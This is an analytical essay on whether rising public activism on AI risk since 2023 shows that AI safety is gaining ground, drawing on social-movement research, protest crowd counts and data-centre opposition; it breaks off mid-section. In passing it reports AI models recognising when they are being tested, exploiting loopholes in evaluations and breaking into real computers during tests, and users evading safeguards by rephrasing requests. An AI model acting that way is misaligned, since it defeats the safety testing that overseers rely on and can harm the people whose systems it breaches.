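# Why growing public activism on AI risk does not by itself show that AI safety is gaining ground

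## What would it mean for AI safety efforts to gain ground?

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or the systems' own unprompted actions. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, which a few large developers build. Engineers train such a system on huge amounts of data, adjusting its internal settings when it makes mistakes, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Even they poorly understand how the finished system produces its behaviour.

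*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts fears about AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from an assistant inventing a fact to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include large job losses and people's growing dependence on machines for their judgement. Fraud already has documented victims, but when the report was written, the evidence for risks from future, more capable systems came largely from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Campaigners on AI risk tend to have the most severe risks in mind, including human extinction.

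Efforts to reduce these dangers include technical safety work, governance work and field-building. Technical safety work is research and engineering that makes AI systems behave safely or shows whether they do. A large part of it is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Another part is testing, for instance to find out before release whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Governance work deals with the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that constrain how companies build AI and how people use it. Examples include drafting a statute on incident reports and setting up a government testing laboratory. Field-building means increasing the people, organisations and money devoted to technical safety and governance, for example through a fellowship that trains 30 new researchers. The fellowship does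 not immediately make any AI system safer, and its value depends on what the researchers go on to do.

Activism on AI risk is public collective action, such as open letters, protests, petitions and campaigns, in which people ask companies or governments to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. It has multiplied since 2023, and many people find that encouraging because they infer from it that safety is gaining ground.

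Activism could make AI safer through a series of plausible steps. Activists persuade the public, the public presses governments and companies to act, these adopt rules and pay for research, and the systems become safer. But growing activism is evidence only about the start of this chain, and concluding that AI is safer requires every later step to hold as well.

### Five things that can move separately

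Discussions of whether AI safety is "winning" often run together five things that someone could measure one by one:

1. Public activism: how many people sign, march and campaign, and how often.
2. Public opinion: what the population at large thinks. This includes salience, the weight people give an issue against others, for instance when they vote.
3. The size of the safety field: the people, organisations and money in technical safety and governance work.
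4. Rules and company practice: what the law demands of developers, and what developers do without a legal demand. A binding rule has a penalty or an enforcing body behind it. A voluntary commitment has neither.
5. The safety of deployed systems: how likely the AI systems in use are to cause serious harm, and how bad that harm would be.

Activism, opinion and the size of the field are inputs. The safety of deployed systems is the outcome everyone in the field says they want. Rules and company practice lie in between, because pressure and expertise help produce them and their value depends on how they affect those systems.

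Activism and public opinion are distinct, though they seem closely related. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) excludes public opinion from its definition of a movement, partly because opinion may affect political outcomes directly. A committed minority can march twice as often without changing anyone else's views, and an alarming accident can quickly shift opinion without any marches. Opinion may also shift without the issue becoming more important to voters, so a person who tells a pollster that AI needs regulation may still vote based on food prices.

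Efforts to turn public pressure into a working law can also stall at several stages. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content of a bill, passing it and implementing it, and they report that protest has the most influence at the agenda stage. A bill on AI testing might get a hearing thanks to protesters, which would look like success, but then lose its penalties in committee, pass, and wait years for an agency with staff who can run the tests.

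The safety field can grow only if somebody funds the posts and people with the right skills take them. Public concern does not by itself ensure either, so it takes evidence to show whether headcount has in fact risen with concern. A bigger field also does not guarantee safer systems. A new technique protects nobody until a developer adopts it, and one that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

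The step from rules to safety is the one outsiders are most likely to take for granted. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verifying compliance and accountability. A government with these weaknesses can have a strategy, a responsible ministry and an advisory council and still be unable to find out whether a particular model is dangerous. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the arrangements existed, because the assessment did not measure how any AI system behaves.

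Full compliance with a safety law does not guarantee safer models either. Suppose a law requires developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities, and every developer obeys. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore test a model in good faith and still miss a dangerous ability, leaving the model as dangerous as it would have been without the law.

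Company practice raises the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Publishing them is a real change in what companies do, and some safeguards did improve, making it harder to trick a model into giving harmful answers. But users could still sometimes get such answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, which a count of frameworks would not show.

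Activism can also get credit for safety improvements that had other causes. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, names interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties as forces that act on political change alongside social movements. He argues that a claim that a movement caused a change needs an account of how particular activities led to it, not just evidence that the two occurred together. AI developers have commercial reasons to fix some faults, since customers do not like unreliable products. If AI systems became safer during a wave of protest, the timing alone would not show how much the protesters had contributed.

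### Safety relative to danger

AI safety efforts gain ground only if safety improves relative to the danger posed by the systems that developers are building. In the same way, a town that raises its flood wall by half a metre is better protected only if the river's high-water mark has risen by less than that. Safety activity can therefore grow even while safety falls further behind the danger.

In a toy example with imaginary numbers, "capacity" is how much useful safety work the field can do in a year, and "need" is how much it would take to keep the danger at an acceptable level. Both start at 1. Capacity then grows by 25% a year, which would be fast for most professions, while need doubles every year.

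| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety capacity | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Need | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Capacity divided by need | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Suppose a field can at first meet all of the need for its work, but its capacity grows 25% a year while the need doubles. The share of the need it covers is then multiplied by 1.25/2, or 0.625, each year. After two years, the field is more than 50% larger but covers only 39% of the need. After five years, its capacity has tripled, but it covers less than a tenth of the need. People in the field could still truthfully report that it had never been bigger. To keep covering the whole need, capacity would also have to double every year.

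The result depends on how fast need grows. If need grew by 20% a year, it would reach 1.44 after two years, and the ratio would rise to about 1.09. The field would be slowly gaining ground with the same growth in its own activity. So the growth of safety work or activism does not show whether safety is gaining ground unless the growth of the danger is also known.

The toy model leaves out several factors. Capacity depends on methods as well as headcount, and one good method can add more capacity than a thousand extra researchers. The starting point also matters, because a field that began with ten times the capacity it needed could lose ground at the rate in the table for nearly five years before it fell short. The capacity needed may also change unevenly. It could jump when a model crosses some threshold of ability, or fall if developers chose to build less dangerous kinds of systems.

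A harder problem is that there is no agreed unit for measuring need, as there is for the height of a river. The obvious measure for AI would be a count of harms, but the counts are poor. Bengio and colleagues say there is limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-enabled scams and similar abuses are, and the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of its 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Better records would still provide little information about a catastrophe that has not happened yet, which is the kind of harm many campaigners fear most.

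One could instead measure the abilities of AI systems, on the reasoning that more capable AI needs more safety work, but a test score is hard to convert into an amount of danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Danger also depends on circumstances outside the model. The same skill in chemistry is a bigger worry in a system that anyone can download and modify than in one whose developer screens users and watches for abuse.

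The need for AI safety is also hard to add up, because it covers fraud, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. There is no common scale for deciding how many defrauded pensioners are as serious as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of a powerful system. That is partly a question of values, which more data would not settle. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote in a foreword to the review by Bengio and colleagues that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

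The comparison is still meaningful if researchers make it one danger at a time. For weapons, they can estimate how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards and how much help an attacker who succeeded would get. If the effort rises faster than the help from one generation of models to the next, that is some evidence that safety is gaining ground on weapons, but it is not evidence about loss of control.

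### Acceptance without new advantages

Sociologists faced a similar problem when they tried to decide which protest movements had succeeded. The best-known attempt is William Gamson's study of 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson used two measures of success, which Giugni (1998) explains in *Was It Worth the Effort?*. Acceptance means that a group's opponents come to recognise it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. New advantages means that the people the group acts for gain something during the challenge or its aftermath.

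A group can win acceptance from the authorities without the benefits, or the benefits without acceptance. Gamson called the first outcome co-optation and the second preemption. He called it a full response when a group wins both, and collapse when it wins neither.

Some apparent successes of AI campaigns may be co-optation. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, describe this as a way of absorbing challengers by working with them while conceding nothing new, after which the challengers no longer look independent and lose their legitimacy. When a minister invites campaigners to a summit, a parliamentary committee takes their evidence, or a chief executive says in an interview that their worries are reasonable, the campaigners have won acceptance. Acceptance is fairly easy to win in AI, where the heads of several leading companies have themselves warned in public about the dangers.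 If those companies go on training larger systems at the same speed and under the same rules, the campaigners have gained no new advantage, and a loss of legitimacy may even leave them worse off.

Real cases don't always fit neatly under one of the four labels. The American nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s wanted to halt the arms race. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, an undated university course text, it put arms control on President Reagan's agenda and pushed him into negotiations with the Soviet Union, which eventually produced a treaty. It did not halt the arms race. How successful it was depends on whether one compares the result with what the movement demanded or with what would have happened without it. The same text describes the Townsend Movement, which campaigned from 1934 for a pension of $200 a month for Americans aged 60 or over. The plan never became law,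 but the movement influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which benefited the elderly.

Cases like these are partly why scholars grew unhappy with "success" as a measure. Giugni points out that it treats a movement as if all its members wanted the same thing. Some campaigners on AI risk want a halt to frontier AI and others want compulsory testing, so a law that allowed developers to continue after passing a test would be a victory for the second group and a defeat for the first. Amenta and colleagues add that a movement can achieve its goals and still do very little for the people it meant to help.

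That last possibility is a serious one for AI, because campaigners are asking for measures whose effect on safety is uncertain. The political scientist Paul Schumaker, whose scheme Giugni also describes, distinguished five ways a government can respond to a movement: access (officials listen to the group), agenda (they take up its issue), policy (they adopt the law it wants), output (they carry out the law) and impact (the original problem is eased). A government can respond in the first four ways while the problem persists. For example, a movement against dangerous AI could win a law that inspectors fully enforce, but the law might not make AI safer because it requires the wrong test.

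## How large has public activism on AI risk become since 2023?

Public activism on AI risk has grown from a handful of protesters in 2023 to marches of several hundred people, perhaps a thousand, in 2026. These crowds are still small compared with those for other causes. Far more Americans have organised against the data centres where companies train and run AI systems, but their objections are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise.

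### From two people to several hundred

In May 2023 a few protesters turned out when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a talk in London. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, began the same year. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, says the group's first protest drew only him and the fellow campaigner who organised it. They protested outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

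Protests were still small two years later. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. That September some activists tried hunger strikes instead, which can get press coverage without a crowd. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the San Francisco group Stop AI, sat outside the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Michaël Trazzi sat outside Google DeepMind.

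The first sizeable march took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new British campaign. Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had founded Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. About 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. The day ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

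On 21 March, a group called Stop the AI Race, with Trazzi as organiser, marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) put the crowd at nearly 200. The marchers wanted the companies' chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause, meaning they would stop building more capable systems if the other leading developers did too.

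Protests then became more frequent. Campaigners marched again in July. The mood changed in early September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people in the field earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI UK demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the demonstration to another Anthropic researcher's warning that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Campaigners also rallied on 17 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, and marched in several cities on 14 November.

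In August, experienced campaigners in the United States founded Irreplaceable to press for federal legislation on AI. They were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. On 20 October the group organised a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. Participants demanded a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress had set some rules. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

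Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, in the largest offering on record, and people protested in San Francisco and New York. More than 100 people demonstrated at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. Coxon was also in the crowd. In New York, protesters rushed to block the door of the Nasdaq stock exchange in Times Square. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, reported at least four arrests there.

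Two days later PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion followed the same route on 5 December for their "March Against the Machines", carrying giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

### How good are the counts?

None of these crowd figures comes with an explanation of how it was obtained, and several come from the organisers, who want a high number.

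The London march of 28 February is the best documented. PauseAI claimed more than 300 people. Transformer reported an estimate of 300 at the peak, and said Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. These figures can all be right, because people come and go, but citing 500 as the size of the march would overstate its estimated peak by two thirds.

The only visible source for the size of the March protest in San Francisco is Trazzi, who organised it. The "nearly 200" in exchange4media's article matches the wording of a social media post by Trazzi that the article reproduces. In the same post, Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history, which it may well have been.

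Turnout at the November march in London is harder to establish. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency, put it at "hundreds". Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gave around 1,000 without saying who had counted. That figure may have come from PauseAI, since the same sentence repeats PauseAI's description of the rally as its largest to date. For 5 December, Mills reported hundreds of marchers, while Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, an article in Telugu, called the protest massive and gave no number.

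This affects any claim about how fast the movement has grown. Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". If 300 people marched in February and 1,000 in November, turnout doubled about every five months, which would support Miller's claim. If "hundreds" in November meant 400, the doubling time was 21 months. Someone who compared those 400 with Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for February would conclude that the movement was shrinking. It is clear enough that the movement has grown since 2023, because no plausible miscount could explain an increase from two people to several hundred, but how fast it grew over the past year is unknown.

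The most reliable crowd figure from the autumn is probably the one for the protest at Anthropic's headquarters. Pho and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) both reported more than 100 people, though Pho noted that the crowd had thinned considerably by the afternoon.

Other measures make the movement look bigger. The "fifty cities" figure for the walkout counts places, so it does not show how many people took part. If every site had drawn two dozen people, as OpenAI's office did, the national total would have been about 1,200. San Francisco may not have been typical, and some campuses could have drawn many more people on a weekday than an office district did.

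Sign-ups have the opposite weakness, because they count people who may never do anything else. "Tens of thousands" must mean at least 20,000. Even if PauseAI's November march drew 1,000 people, and all of them had signed up in September, at most one in 20 new supporters attended what the group called its largest rally. Many of the others presumably live far from London, and some may write to their MPs instead, but filling in a form still takes less commitment than spending a Saturday at a march.

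The February march was the biggest AI protest Britain had seen at the time, but Transformer described it as tiny compared with some of London's recent protests for other causes.

### Who takes part, and what do they want?

Some of the protesters are, as one would expect, people with scientific or technical training who fear an AI catastrophe. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has paused her degree to try to prevent it. She volunteers for PauseAI and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. At the February march, Transformer's reporter met Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence. He doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic but found the speed of progress alarming. His main worry was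 the scenario in philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

Many others on the same march had come for other reasons. Three picture-book authors and illustrators were angry that AI companies had used artists' work without permission and might replace them. One had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would restrict AI to legitimate purposes. A speaker who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Marchers often brought up data centres and their water use, as might be expected at a march supported by Global Action Plan, a group that coordinated several demonstrations against British data centres that weekend.

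Military uses of AI came up too, though less than the reporter expected. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had dominated AI news that week, and PauseAI's organising director spoke about the dangers of autonomous weapons. But the marchers whom the reporter asked about the dispute hadn't been following it, which means that, to their credit, the organisers had reached well beyond the few people who read AI policy news.

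The groups' demands differ as much as the marchers' worries. PauseAI wants a global pause on frontier research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely. Some protesters at Anthropic's headquarters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Pull the Plug says in its *About Us* that it is not anti-AI, and asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, juries of ordinary people whose decisions on AI would be binding. Its invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, pressure on public services and damage to the environment, but not human extinction. Kumar likewise found the marchers worried about jobs and inequality.

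The two protests on the day of Anthropic's share offering also had different emphases. In San Francisco, protesters' concerns ranged from a financial bubble to companies doing their own research with models they can't control. The New York protest centred on pensions. Its organisers, Stop Funding Billionaires, feared that index funds would buy the shares and leave teachers and firefighters with the losses if AI companies crashed. One person arrested there objected to military and immigration enforcement uses of AI and to "stealing water for data centers", and demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development".

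So someone can demand a freeze for reasons that have little to do with AI escaping human control. Artists, too, have other reasons for their activism. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes them organising with other activists over copyright, jobs and creative control, after a wave of online mockery of "AI slop" (low-quality machine-made content).

If a slowdown would make AI safer, it arguably matters little whether the people asking for it fear for humanity or for the market in children's illustration. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the February marchers that people with different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. Lurken argued that worries about present harms and about future catastrophes need not compete.

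A coalition of these groups might well lose many of its marchers if it won concessions short of a slowdown. A law that made AI companies pay artists would satisfy the illustrators, and better rules for pension funds would address the main complaint in New York. Neither would make a frontier model less likely to help with a weapon or escape its developer's control. Crowd counts therefore overstate how many people are protesting about the most severe risks, probably by a lot for the marches that Pull the Plug and Stop Funding Billionaires led.

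### The larger fight over data centres

Local opposition to data centres in the United States is far bigger than any of this, and it has stopped projects. The main source of figures is Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered roughly the two years to early 2025. Fortune (2026) reports Data Center Watch's count of groups at the end of 2025, and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the value of the projects affected in 2025. The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), its fuller version of that summary (Data Center Watch, 2026), and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

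| Period | Opposition groups | Projects blocked or delayed | Value of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to early 2025 | 142 | – | $64 billion |
| 2025 | 396 (end of year) | – | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 833 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 843 | 45 | $68 billion |

By March 2026 there were groups in every state except Hawaii. The number of groups more than doubled in the first quarter but barely changed in the second, and the value of the projects affected fell by nearly half. The opposition may have levelled off, or the first quarter may have been exceptional. Some of the first-quarter increase may also have come from Data Center Watch getting better at finding groups. Even so, the projects affected in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period, and one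 petition against a project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures.

Politicians have responded. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, including proposals from both parties for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that, by September, state and local governments were increasingly acting before developers had proposed any specific project. By then, New York had launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and Cleveland's council had approved a temporary pause.

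Very little of this opposition is about AI safety, judging by what the opponents say. Data Center Watch's first summary described them as "largely motivated by local concerns", such as higher utility bills, water consumption, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Fortune quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who objected that the utility's customers, not the developer, would pay for infrastructure improvements. Statewide and national organisations had joined by early 2026, but they too talked about energy, water, land and bills.

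The two kinds of opposition object to different things. Most of the complaints in those lists would disappear if the developer paid for its own power lines, used hardly any water for cooling and built where nobody could hear the machines, or if it moved to the next county. A PauseAI member would object just as much, because the data centre would still produce the same AI systems. Where the two overlap, it seems to be mainly because AI risk protesters also object to data centres. Protesters at OpenAI's office in October held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the December marchers in London wanted limits on data centre growth, but the American local campaigns rarely seem to take up the fear of losing control of AI.

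Opponents of data centres could still slow frontier AI without meaning to. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train their most capable models, and blocking a data centre denies them the same amount whether the campaign was about noise or the risk of human extinction. For people who think a slowdown would make AI safer, this is the most promising part of the movement.

But the headline values overstate how much computing power the campaigns have taken away. They combine blocked projects with delayed ones, and in Data Center Watch's first summary only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. A delayed data centre may open a year late, and a blocked one may be built elsewhere. Vincent (2026) reported in *CBRE* that data centre construction reached a record in the first half of 2026. Capacity in the main American markets had reached 10.9 gigawatts and only 1.4% of it was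 vacant, although local approvals had joined power and fibre connections as a constraint on where companies could build. In October the data firm Industrial Info Resources acknowledged in *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* that the cancellations and moratoria were real, but found that developers were starting new projects faster than ever.

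## Why does activism rise, and what can its rise tell us?

Activism on AI risk could have grown since 2023 because AI became more dangerous, because campaigners gained money and experience, or because politicians became easier to persuade. Sociologists have debated explanations like these for decades, mostly in studies of civil rights and nuclear power. Their findings suggest that a rise in activism is weak evidence about whether safety is gaining ground, because activism can rise whether safety is improving or getting worse.

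### Alarming events

The simplest explanation is that people protest when something frightening happens. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Missouri Western State University's *Walter Cronkite* (2016), the health effects were not serious, but more than 100,000 people fled their homes, and a later rally in New York drew over 200,000. Koopmans and Duyvendak recount in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* that the sociologist Edward Walsh found a strong increase in antinuclear activity in the region around the plant after the accident. Sociologists call such a trigger a "suddenly imposed grievance", a harm or threat that an event forces on people all at once.

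James Jasper, another sociologist, added the idea of a moral shock, an event or piece of news that outrages people so much that they want to act, even if they don't know anyone in the movement. Most research on recruitment had stressed friends, family and earlier activism, which can't easily explain why strangers turn up. A movement may draw people in both ways at once. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, compared four protest groups that formed after the Three Mile Island accident and found two separate paths into protest.

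If alarming events explain activism on AI risk, it should grow in jumps soon after bad news, and many newcomers should have no earlier ties to the movement. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the 1979 nuclear accident to consider what might follow a "warning shot", in which AI visibly causes significant but not catastrophic damage. According to the post, Americans became much more worried about nuclear power after the accident and successfully demanded more regulation.

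But the same shock can have very different effects in neighbouring countries, as Koopmans and Duyvendak showed with the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Nobody in Western Europe could see or feel the radiation, and in the first weeks nobody could say reliably where it was worst. They counted antinuclear protests in four countries, using one national newspaper in each. After Chernobyl, protests surged in Germany. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, and France had slightly more protests but no significant rise in participation. Nothing changed in the Netherlands, where the few rallies campaigners organised attracted only a few dozen people.

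Germany already had a vigorous campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The campaign had brought out 80,000 people less than a month before the disaster. The Social Democrats, one of the two largest parties, also opposed the plant. The Dutch movement had mostly demobilised after losing a campaign in 1981. The Dutch government, facing an election, also quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters with little to oppose. Walsh's own work allows for such differences. *Emergence of Interest Groups (1985)*, a report on radioactive waste, quotes Walsh's observation that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available".

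### Organisation and money

McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, went further and argued that grievances are sometimes only a secondary cause of protest. They were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to support a movement, provided the movement is well organised and can use the resources of some established elite. On that assumption, the supply of money, labour and organisation changes over time, while discontent is always sufficient. They even allowed that "issue entrepreneurs" could create the discontent themselves. One of their examples is Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Elderly Americans formed groups to lobby for it only after the legislation was before Congress, and a lobbying group set up by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them.

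This theory starts from a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described. If campaigners make AI safer, people who stayed at home benefit as much as people who marched, so why would anyone march? McCarthy and Zald pointed to organisations, which can make taking part easier or more rewarding. They expected movements to grow when people and institutions had more time and money to spare. On this theory, AI campaigning should grow when donors, staff and experienced organisers arrive, whether or not AI systems have become more dangerous.

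The careers of AI campaign leaders fit this fairly well. Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable both had founders from older movements, and each held a major event within months of starting. Building a network of supporters from nothing that fast is hard, so the founders presumably brought much of it with them.

One part of the movement had money early. The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the best-known open letter of 2023, was founded in 2014. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth more than $600 million on paper. PauseAI started with almost nothing, but by 2026 it had several people in leadership posts.

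A list of job titles can't show whether paid staff caused PauseAI's growth or were hired with money that the growth brought in. The same question came up about the civil rights movement, which received large sums from outside. In *Social Movements*, McAdam, McCarthy and Zald report that this money seems to have followed the movement's major growth, in which case the money did not cause that growth. Answering the question for PauseAI would require comparing its income and paid staff for each year with its turnout and membership.

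### Political openings

A third group of sociologists looked at the politics around a movement. The classic case is Doug McAdam's study of civil rights, which Meyer (2004) summarises in *Protest and Political Opportunities*. The collapse of the southern cotton economy, black migration to northern cities and a decline in lynchings made organising less dangerous and black voters more valuable to politicians. The Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools then gave activists a reason to think they could win.

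Researchers call conditions like these political opportunities. Tarrow (2016), in *Power in Movement*, uses them to explain why movements surge and decline in cycles. Kriesi lists the four kinds Tarrow distinguishes: access to formal politics, unstable political alignments, possible allies, and conflict within the elite. AI activism should therefore grow when ministers start to listen or when the heads of leading companies quarrel in public. A surge would then be encouraging, because it would mean people had noticed a real chance to change policy.

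The theory has done poorly in tests. Meyer describes one in which Jeff Goodwin and a large team reviewed 100 books on movements, from a rebellion in the Philippines to the Harlem Renaissance, looking for four kinds of opportunity. They found at least one in only 59 of the books. In at least a third of the cases where opportunities mattered, reduced access to politics seemed important, which is the opposite of an opening. The test was rather weak, since Goodwin's coders often disagreed with each other and some of the books were about artistic movements that made no political demands.

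Meyer's research on American campaigns against nuclear weapons suggests that a surge in activism can be a discouraging sign. The campaigns reached the most people when government policy was especially hostile and the usual routes to influence seemed closed, which was also when they were least likely to get the policies they wanted.

Meyer reconciles this with the civil rights case by comparing how much political access each group had at the start. People shut out of politics need some opening before they can mobilise, whereas well-connected, largely middle-class groups like the peace campaigners can already lobby, and they protest when lobbying stops working. Campaigners on AI risk seem closer to the peace campaigners, since many are highly educated and a few have worked for the companies they now oppose. If so, a surge in their protests may mean that quieter persuasion has failed.

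### The surges of 2023 and September 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, thousands of people had signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and PauseAI had held its first protests. ChatGPT showed a huge number of people what AI could already do, which may have shocked anyone who had thought such systems were decades away. But ChatGPT had not caused a disaster, so it was not much of a grievance in Walsh's sense.

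Resources explain more about that year. A well-funded nonprofit could circulate a letter around the world in days, while PauseAI had hardly any members to call on. Political openings explain less, because most came after the letter appeared in March 2023. Sam Altman testified before the US Senate in May, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November. These events may have kept campaigners going.

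Protests then stayed small for two years while AI systems became far more capable. If activism depended only on the level of danger, it should have grown steadily.

The surge of September 2026 had clearer triggers. Over the summer, companies had reported that their AI systems had broken into real computers during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a thread of seven posts accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the thread at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's thread on leaving OpenAI in 2024. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.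 It was Hubinger's extinction estimate that IBTimes UK linked to the Downing Street protest.

The timing makes this look like a moral shock, and the tens of thousands of people who signed up to PauseAI UK within days can't all have had friends in the group. But the news also reached a movement that was ready for it, as news of Chernobyl did in Germany. PauseAI had already helped organise a sizeable march in February. When Leike warned in 2024 that OpenAI was neglecting safety, the campaign groups were much weaker, and their protests were still small a year later. The comparison is imperfect because Coxon's warning was starker and the break-ins had made it easier to believe.

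Even a shock this widely seen turned few viewers into activists. If "tens of thousands" of sign-ups meant 99,000, PauseAI UK would have gained one supporter for every 1,700 views of Coxon's thread. Many of those views came from other countries or were repeat views, but most people who saw the warning evidently took no action that a campaign group could count.

Political opportunity theory fits this surge too easily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly agreed with most of what Coxon had said and then published a plan to keep building, according to paddo. Such a concession from a powerful man would count as an opening on Tarrow's list. In Washington, however, the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence", as the Associated Press put it in PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). One could therefore explain the surge by Amodei's concession or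 by resistance in Congress, and that same resistance could have explained the lack of a surge. Meyer complains that scholars often add new kinds of opportunity instead of discarding the ones that failed.

### What a surge should do to someone's beliefs

The same crowds could have gathered outside Downing Street in September whether AI safety was gaining or losing ground. Perhaps researchers inside the companies can finally speak openly, their bosses are conceding the argument, and people join because they think they can win. Or perhaps AI systems are becoming dangerous faster than anyone can make them safe, insiders are leaving in despair, and people join because they are frightened.

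Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much those people should change anyone's mind. The update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a surge if safety is gaining ground divided by the probability of a surge if it isn't. For someone who starts at even odds, the updated probability that safety is gaining ground is the first of these probabilities divided by their sum.

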